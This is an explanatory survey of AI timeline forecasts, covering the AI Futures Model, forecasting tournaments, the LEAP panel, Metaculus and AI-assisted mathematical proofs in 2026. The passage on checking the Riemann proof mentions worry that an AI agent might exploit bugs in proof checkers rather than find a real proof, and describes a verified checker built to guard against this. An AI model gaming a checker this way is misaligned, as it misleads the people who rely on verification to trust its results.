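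Other people gave late dates without predicting slow progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think the scores are weak evidence of when AI will match people at work.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, made an argument of this kind in June 2025 in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*. Patel had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce the show, and concluded that large companies were holding back because the models were hard to use as workers, not out of conservatism. The models lacked what Patel called continual learning. A new employee may be of little use at first but improves for months by absorbing corrections and context, whereas a model can be told about its mistakes but doesn't build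 up skill in the job this way. Patel expected that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as people do.

By December, AI companies were paying suppliers to build practice environments for individual skills, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* takes this as evidence against early dates. Patel argues that this training is a waste of money if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't close if they won't. He expected a first version of continual learning within a year but thought it might take another five to ten years to reach human level, a view he changed in 2026.

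Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that "the year of agents" would more likely be a decade. According to Willison, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy meant an agent that a manager would treat like an employee or an intern, a stricter definition than many programmers use. This forecast was about useful agents, though people often repeat it as ten years to AGI, as the interview's title does. Karpathy later said that ten years to AGI should be considered optimistic.

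Kokotajlo named continual learning and learning from few examples as the two most plausible limits on current methods. But he doubted that AI would need either ability to automate AI research. A company could retrain its models often on the experience of all its deployed agents, give them large collections of notes to consult, and quickly build practice environments for whatever they did badly. If that were enough to automate the research, the automated researchers could then work on continual learning. Patel's argument is therefore stronger against early dates for office work in general than against early dates for coding inside an AI company, where results are easy to check and the company can retrain the model. The disagreement is about whether automating that coding would quickly lead to automating office work in general.

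### The AI Futures Model of December 2025

Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues replaced the scenario's model at the end of 2025. The new model starts from projections of a leading company's computing power and research staff, both of which grow more slowly in later years. It then runs many simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities and follows each through three stages.

The first stage ends with the AC. The modellers estimate the effective compute an AC requires by extending METR's time-horizon trend and guessing the time horizon at which AI could replace a company's programmers. As AI takes over more of the coding, software improves faster and effective compute reaches the required level sooner. Slower growth in chips and staff delays that point.

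In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, or skill at choosing experiments. Faster coding helps less and less, because even a company with unlimited programmers has to wait for chips to run its experiments. Better taste gets more out of each experiment. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). The stage's length depends on how good AI's taste is when coding is automated and how quickly it improves.

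From then on, AI improves its own research ability, and the outcome depends on whether its taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of research speed takes a year. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last, so ten would take a little over three years. In the new model's middle case, each takes 1.2 times as long, so ten would take 26 years. Those figures count only improvements in taste, and extra chips shorten both. AI Futures Project found that doublings got faster in 38% of simulations, and that 17% of simulations were at least as explosive as the old model.

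Kokotajlo and Lifland entered their own estimates and then adjusted the results by judgment.

| Median date | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| AC, from the model | Late 2029 | Late 2030 |
| AC, after adjustment | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| TED-AI, after adjustment | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland added a year and a half for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment in April 2025, when he chose 2030 for the superhuman coder instead of the preferred model's December 2028, and he thought that adjustment had proved right. After the AC, however, he expected faster progress than the model projected, because it leaves out AI's work on chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. Kokotajlo's forecast gave about a 50% chance of TED-AI by the end of 2030, and Lifland's gave a much lower chance.

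The forecast still depended heavily on the shape of the time horizon curve. With Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, replacing the accelerating trend with a steady one moved the AC date from 2029 to 2034. A steady trend with the recent doubling time of four months gave 2030.

With Lifland's middle values, the superhuman coder arrived in January 2027 in the old model and in December 2031 in the new one. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The old model treated doubling research effort as though it would double the rate of progress forever. Slower growth in computing and staff added a year, and counting the chips needed for experiments added another. Updated estimates added the last year, including about seven months because 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than expected. Most of the shift therefore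 came from corrections to the model, and only a small part came from AI progressing more slowly than expected in 2025.

### How the press reported the change

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the AI 2027 team had pushed back its forecast of when AI might destroy humanity. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said the team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027", with superintelligence in 2034.

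AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists three mistakes in coverage of this kind. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Several compared the most likely year from the old forecast with a median from the new one, which makes the change look larger. Several presented the default dates on the project's website as Kokotajlo's, when they were based on Lifland's estimates.

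Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved about two and a half years later, from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's about three and a half, from 2031 to the start of 2035. The authors accepted some of the blame because they had not prominently displayed their old medians or their new most likely years. The title, which names a single year, probably contributed too.

### Grading the scenario

Because the scenario attaches numbers to dates, its authors could check them. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, calculated a pace of progress for each measure. A simple way to work one out is

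pace = time the scenario took to reach a level ÷ time reality took to reach it

For example, the scenario had a leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was valued at that amount in October, six months after publication, so the actual pace was about one third of the scenario's.

The other measures varied widely. The best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Computing power was mostly on pace. The 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty graph that titotal had criticized. Uplift was behind, mainly because the starting estimate, made before METR's trial, was too high. AI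 Futures Project later judged that uplift had only reached the level estimated for early 2025 by the end of that year.

Averaging by category gave 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo summarized as roughly 65%. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse guide. New data had raised their estimate to about 75% by July 2026, and in August they put it at 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and averaging method. Part of that rise may come from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, when SWE-bench scores had fallen well short of the forecast, rather than from faster progress.

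The scenario's final year begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, reaching that point would take 32 months, which puts it in December 2027.

| Pace | The scenario's January 2027 arrives in | The scenario's end of 2027 arrives in |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the dates for 65% were too early, because growth in computing and research staff would slow. Correcting for this moved the final year of the scenario to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

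The stretched calendar is less reliable for the scenario's final year than for the period before it. The grades mostly cover trends in money, chips and test scores, but nearly all of the scenario's rapid progress in 2027 comes from AI doing the research. Uplift is the measure closest to that process, and it was still well behind the others in August. An AC could therefore arrive on a date in the middle column, and superintelligence could still come much later than the table implies.

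## 2022 to 2026: forecasting panels and how their predictions scored

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded a scenario they had written themselves, but comparing different kinds of forecaster requires many people to answer the same precise questions in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two large projects of this kind, a tournament in 2022 and a panel that has answered monthly surveys since 2025. On the questions that can be scored so far, almost every group expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters, who have the best records on world events, were among the furthest off.

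### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, notes that participants stopped updating their answers on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

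The participants predicted when two milestones for advanced AI would be reached. The first was the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirming that AGI exists. The second was a single system passing four tests: conversing for two hours with judges trying to expose it as a machine, answering questions from many fields of expertise, solving interview-level programming problems, and learning the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from no more than 100 hours of play.

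| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| By 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| By 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Median date for the four tests | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |

About 30 superforecasters answered the Bostrom question, but only five AI specialists did, so the 9% is the median of five answers. The wording of the question also affected the forecasts. A follow-up survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labor or would change the world about as much. Superforecasters gave that a 13% chance by 2070, which is less than they had given for 2050.

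In January 2023, Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters who follow AI closely, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030. To count as AGI, a system had to pass a hard version of the Turing test against a very able human with access to experts. The different definitions and the release of ChatGPT probably explain some of the gap between 1% and 31%. But both groups had excellent records of forecasting world events and still disagreed widely, so such a record is weak evidence of who is right about AGI.

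The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of them concerned what AI could do. The table shows the probability each group gave to the result that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
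| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were too optimistic about some other technologies, so these low figures don't reflect a general tendency to underestimate technology. They expected green hydrogen to become cheaper than it did, and they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 by a factor of at least 30. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than a simple program that extended existing trends.

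Forecasters had made the same error before the tournament. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. On MATH and similar tests, AI scored at the extreme upper end of what experts and superforecasters had thought possible.

### A standing panel of experts

The institute's second project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe recruiting 339 experts of the kind policymakers would consult: heavily cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey and write out their reasons.

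For most quantities, each panelist gives a median, a low value that they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. The institute publishes the median of the panelists' medians. For example, the median expert expected people in the United States to use generative AI in 18% of their working hours by 2030, with a low value of 9%.

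A single median doesn't show how much the panelists disagreed. When Murphy and colleagues combined the panelists' full distributions, about half of the total spread came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from differences between experts. Computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers gave similar answers on average, so most of the disagreement must be within professions.

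Some questions ask panelists to predict what the panel itself will say. The institute does this because it can count votes in 2030, whereas nobody can objectively score an opinion on whether progress was "rapid". But the answers are easy to misread. The first LEAP report said the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most resemble a scenario of rapid AI progress. titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that panelists had been asked to predict what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030.

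The difference can be large. In one of titotal's examples, an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and that the panel would report it 90% of the time if it happened and 20% of the time if progress was slower. The chance that the panel reports rapid progress is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. The institute corrected its wording but argued that the mistake did not greatly affect the report's findings.

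### Spring 2026: an 80% chance of AGI this century

LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, was the first to produce forecast dates for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute used its own demanding definition of AGI, a commercially available system that outperforms very good professionals of 2025 across all office work.

The table gives the chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the predicted dates if that happens.

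| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| 25% chance by, if it happens | 2039 | – |
| 50% chance by, if it happens | 2050 | 2047 |
| 75% chance by, if it happens | 2065 | – |

Allowing for the 80% chance before 2100 lowers the 25% chance by 2039 to roughly 20%, but the median of the panelists' own overall chances could be quite different. Suppose three panelists give chances before 2100 of 50%, 80% and 100%, and conditional chances by 2039 of 25%, 10% and 60%, respectively. The medians are 80% and 25%, which multiply to 20%, but the panelists' overall chances by 2039 are 12.5%, 8% and 60%, with a median of 12.5%. If their conditional chances were instead 10%, 60% and 25%, the two medians would be the same, but the median overall chance would be 25%.

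The panel may also take years to agree that AGI has arrived, in which case the technology would precede the forecast date. The institute didn't publish a figure for 2030, but spreading the 20% evenly over the years to 2039 gives about 7% by the end of 2030, or less if panelists think the yearly chance is rising.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did. In this survey, their median was three years earlier than the experts'. The questions and participants differed, so the comparison doesn't measure how much anyone changed their mind, but superforecasters no longer look more skeptical than experts. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public said 2037. Estimates of the task lengths the best models of November 2026 can handle range from about six to 27 hours,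 so AI may already have reached that level.

The institute could directly measure how forecasters' views had changed on one question, about how large AI's impact will be by 2040 on the ten-level scale of technologies. It compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters with the ones they gave in the first survey in summer 2025. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of the 264, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one.

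The next survey produced no new forecast date for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in May and June, experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The institute's definition of AGI counts only systems on sale, so a government could delay AGI under that definition by keeping a finished system off the market.

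### Metaculus: from 2070 to 2030

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, so its AGI questions show how opinion changes between surveys. About 1,900 people have answered *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). The system must be a single piece of software that meets four conditions. According to a copy of the question on another prediction site, the first condition is passing a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can send text, images and audio and actively try to identify the machine.

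The Metaculus definition includes handling physical objects with a robot, which the 2022 tournament's four tests did not, although 80,000 Hours treats the two definitions as the same. Superforecasters in 2022 therefore gave a later date, 2060, for what was probably an easier target.

The history below comes from Metaculus, Hadshar, 80,000 Hours and a copy of the question kept by the Longterm Wiki.

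| Date of forecast | Median for general AI |
|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 |
| October 2022 | 2040 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 |
| February 2026 | 2033 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 |
| About summer 2026 | November 2030 |

The Metaculus median moved about 40 years earlier between 2020 and early 2025. It moved later during 2025, as Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians did, and had returned to 2030 by about the middle of 2026. The middle half of the latest Metaculus forecast runs from March 2028 to October 2036. The median implies roughly an even chance by the end of 2030, compared with perhaps 7% for LEAP's experts. Definitions account for part of the gap, since a system could pass the Metaculus tests and still be unable to do most office jobs. The forecasters also differ, because Metaculus users chose to answer the question, and 80,000 Hours suspects that they are unusually interested in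 AI.

Metaculus users have expected AI progress too early at least once. A second question, on "weakly general" AI, requires one system to pass several narrower tests, such as completing the mathematics part of the SAT from an image and exploring all the rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. According to The Decoder, the median forecast moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. That date passed with the question still open, and the median is now September 2027. One reason no system has met the requirements may be that developers gain little from building one system to pass this odd mixture of tests.

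### Who was too slow, and by how much

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast how AI would progress in 2025. The respondents, most of whom were recruited by the AI Digest newsletter, expected much faster progress than LEAP's experts did. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
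| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with one clear underestimate and one modest overestimate. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also expected revenue to only double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given $19.2 billion, which was still too low.

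*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared LEAP forecasts for 2026 with results up to the autumn. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, so the comparison includes Todd's own answers.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 (median expert); 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% in September 2026 |
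| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above the average of every group) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | About 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most panelists) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most panelists) | 5.7% |

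The size of the error varied widely by measure. Revenue and the time horizon reached the forecast level five to eight months early. On LiveCodeBench Pro, AI was more than a year ahead of the forecast. On FrontierMath, whose problems might each take a doctoral student several days, AI was about four years ahead of the experts' forecast. Only 23% of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more by 2030. The public had expected a score of 50% by then.

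The error on AI at work is less serious than it looks. Murphy and colleagues had told panelists that AI assisted 2% of work hours in 2024. The researchers who produced that figure later revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Panelists who answered 4% were therefore forecasting that this share would double, but it grew by only about 40% from the revised midpoint.

Todd judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did somewhat better. AI researchers in general also predicted progress too late. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code by around 2027, but 80,000 Hours judges that it could do so by 2024 at the latest. Researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems by about 2054. LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would at least substantially help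 solve one by 2040. According to Brune and van Erven, AI had already helped substantially with the Riemann hypothesis by November 2026.

Even *AI 2027* underestimated AI revenue. It forecast that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of the year may have been too high.

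Todd gives two reasons for these errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. Todd also misjudged how scores rise. If a model's ability improves steadily, the odds of a correct answer are multiplied by a similar factor each year. The same improvement in the model can therefore raise a score from 2% to 4% at first and from 10% to 20% later.

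On FrontierMath, this rule predicts well or badly depending on which starting score the forecaster chooses. The best score was 2% when the AI Digest survey opened and 40.7% at the end of 2025, so the odds rose about 34-fold. A second 34-fold rise would give 96% at the end of 2026, close to the 94% reached in September. But OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% soon after the survey opened. From that starting score, the odds little more than doubled by the end of 2025, and a second rise of that size would give only 60% at the end of 2026.

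AI companies' customers spent far more than forecasters expected, but most forecasters were right about the wider economy. They expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds that there hasn't been one. The AI Digest's respondents overestimated public concern over technology, expecting about three times as much as there was.

### Company leaders, on time and late

Leaders of AI companies have generally been too optimistic, but assessments of how badly they missed differ. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and marked four as wrong. Three came from company leaders:

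- Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI had predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The fourth was the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's old prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The one success was a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

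Todd judges the leaders much more favorably, writing that someone who assumed their six-month promises would take six to 18 months would have done "pretty well" over the past year and a half. The two verdicts are compatible, because the Ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a complete miss, while Todd considers how late it was. The Ledger also picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be more extreme than what leaders usually say, and five cases are too few to estimate a reliable success rate.

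Todd's rule works less well for AGI. According to 80,000 Hours, company leaders in January 2025 expected AGI in two to five years. If it takes up to three times that long, as the rule allows, it would arrive between 2027 and 2040. That range includes most of the forecasts, so the rule gives little help in choosing between them. No one has tested the rule over periods longer than 18 months.

Some forecasters give a year without saying what has to happen. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, published in October, ends its forecasts for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that the prediction doesn't define AGI, so Benaich will have nothing to grade it against. Benaich grades the report's predictions every year. Of the previous ten, two were right, five were partly right and three were wrong.

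### Should a surprising score change a forecast of AGI?

A benchmark result is evidence about when AGI will arrive only if people who expect it early would have predicted a different score from people who expect it late. Suppose a forecaster considers two views equally probable, one in which AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 and one in which it has a 5% chance, for an overall chance of 22.5%. If a high score was 50% likely under the first view and 10% likely under the second, seeing one makes the first view five times as probable as the second and raises the overall chance to 34%. If the score was equally likely under both views, the chance stays at 22.5%.

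Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 generally forecast somewhat higher benchmark results than those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, the AI specialists expected AGI earlier than the other forecasters and gave more than twice as much probability to the actual results. Since 2021, forecasts have mostly predicted progress too slowly, and forecasters who made this error on most of the steps so far have reason to suspect they are making it on later ones. Revenue supports this argument because it reflects what customers will pay for rather than how well AI does on tests.

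AI Digest respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) later scored about as well on their 2025 predictions as those who expected it sooner, and if anything slightly better. Accuracy in the 2022 tournament was also unrelated to people's views on the long-run risk of human extinction and other catastrophes, so accurate short-term forecasting may not make someone a better judge of distant events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that nobody can build a track record of forecasting AGI itself, and recommends tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away instead.

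The choice of milestones matters a great deal. RE-Bench tasks give quick, clear feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, people in the industry had hoped that training on mathematics and coding would make models better at messier work. During 2025 it became clear that this mostly wasn't happening. A perfect score on FrontierMath would therefore be little help in predicting when AI could replace an office manager.

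The second argument is a strong reason not to move the date for AGI as LEAP defines it, which requires AI to beat professionals in every office occupation. It is much weaker for an Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher, because programming and mathematics are a large part of the work those systems must do. Forecasters whose FrontierMath predictions were years too late have good reason to move their dates for those two milestones earlier. If AI that automates research would then speed up everything else, they should also move their AGI dates earlier, by an amount that depends on the size of the speedup.

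## 2026: what AI contributed to mathematics and science

Forecasters expect advanced AI to speed up science, and in mathematics it has begun to do so. In autumn 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and settled other problems that most researchers had expected to stay open for decades. Biology, chemistry and medicine also depend on experiments, which AI can't speed up as easily.

### The results of autumn 2026

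Most of the new proofs exist in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

| Date | Result | Source of the proof | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 8 | The Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down under a specially designed outside force | OpenAI model | Lean |
| October 6 | 372 results on open problems | OpenAI model | Lean, for many of them |
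| October 26 | Quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions | OpenAI model | Lean, and a committee of five physicists and mathematicians |
| November 20 | The Navier–Stokes equations can break down without any outside force | Two mathematicians using AI | Lean |
| November 20 | The Riemann hypothesis is true | One mathematician and Claude | Lean, and several independent checking programs |
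| November 24 | The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4 | OpenAI model | Lean, for the exponent |
| November 24 | Linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm, and the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false | OpenAI model | Lean, for the Hirsch conjecture |

The October release was the broadest. An unreleased OpenAI model attempted about 4,000 research problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). It solved or substantially advanced 372 of them, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Most of the results each came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's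 *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, all the attempts together used the equivalent of about 12,000 hours of ChatGPT Pro, or 32 hours for each of the 372 results.

The Navier–Stokes problem took a much larger effort. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the Millennium Prize question is whether they can "blow up", giving an infinite speed at some point. *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (Conover, 2026) reports that OpenAI put thousands of agents on the question. OpenAI says they had a proof after about 88 hours, and that GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 to write it in Lean and check it (quoted in Willison, 2026, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*).

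OpenAI's proof uses an outside force acting on the fluid. The official wording of the problem allows this, so the proof answers the prize question. But the force is unlike anything in nature, and most specialists wanted to know about a fluid without one, as Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*. Within two weeks, three mathematicians proved that OpenAI's blow-up disappears when the force is removed, so its method could not settle the harder question.

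Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic settled it on November 20, with heavy use of AI. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) outlines their strategy. They used a computer to construct an approximate flow that repeats the same pattern at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. The proof has a Lean version, though the written version still needed work.

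OpenAI's agents began with a promising approach, so the 88 hours don't show how long AI would need to solve such a problem from nothing. OpenAI's proof completed a program that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had laid out over several years. OpenAI also had good reason to think the problem was within reach, because it started only after hearing rumors that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. Buckmaster and Alpöge had by then worked on the problem for almost a year, and Buckmaster says that information about their work had reached OpenAI before it sent its first prompt.

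Yang–Mills theory, which dates from 1954, is the basis of the modern physics of subatomic forces. Physicists have calculated with it successfully for decades, but nobody had proved that its quantum version makes mathematical sense in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). OpenAI proved that it does, which answers half of another Millennium Prize problem. The other half, still open, is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI's proof builds partly on work that Tadeusz Balaban published in the 1980s, according to *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026).

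A computer could confirm that the Yang–Mills proof was valid, but not that it proved the right theorem. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. OpenAI has also claimed proofs about more complete theories of particle physics, and the committee released those proofs on November 25 without assessing them.

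Two of the November results concern computation. Multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, takes up much of the computing in science and AI. The schoolbook method needs about *n*³ operations for two *n*-by-*n* matrices. OpenAI proved that the best possible method needs about *n*^2.25 operations when *n* is very large, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). With that method, doubling *n* multiplies the work by about 4.8 instead of eight. The exponent describes only very large matrices, so engineers can't use it to predict how much faster everyday calculations could become.

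Linear programming is the mathematics of finding the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a fleet of trucks. OpenAI's algorithm is "strongly polynomial", meaning that the number of arithmetic steps grows moderately with the size of the problem and doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. Sophie Huiberts, who works on optimization, described finding such an algorithm and the Hirsch conjecture as the field's two big open problems.

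### What the Riemann proof established

The Riemann hypothesis is about prime numbers, which are divisible only by themselves and one. Primes get rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number *t*, about one number in ln *t* is prime, so adding up 1/ln *t* for all *t* up to *x* gives an estimate, called li(*x*), of the number of primes up to *x*. For *x* = 1,000,000, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true count is 78,498.

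The estimate is off by only 130, but nobody knew how large the error could become for much larger numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann showed that the error is a sum of waves, one for each "zero" of the zeta function, a point where the function equals zero. If a zero has real part σ, the height of its wave grows roughly as *x*^σ. Riemann's hypothesis was that σ is exactly ½ for every zero that matters, so that the error grows only slightly faster than the square root of *x*. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld worked out an exact limit that follows from the hypothesis, for every *x* from 2,657 upward:

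|number of primes up to *x* − li(*x*)| < √*x* ln *x* ÷ 8π

The limit is 550 for the primes up to a million. For those up to a trillion, it is about 1.1 million, or 0.003% of the 37.6 billion primes in that range. A single zero with σ = 0.9 would eventually make the error far larger. For numbers of about 40 digits, it could be around 10³⁶ instead of around 10²⁰. Computers had checked trillions of zeros without finding an exception, but there are infinitely many zeros. Until November, nobody could rule out a zero with σ = 0.999.

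Alpöge worked with Claude for months. He guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026). An attempt to write it as ordinary mathematics ran to over 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, 2026).

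Volunteers checked the code in about a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves that exact statement.
- Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

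The last check mattered more than it would have a year earlier because AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes building a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept false proofs. Volunteers used this checker on Alpöge's code.

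On the same day, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a broader version of the hypothesis, written without AI. An expert had been reading the draft for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that about eight hours after Vakil posted it, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it. AI is therefore speeding up the checking of human proofs as well as the search for new ones.

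### Why mathematics moved first

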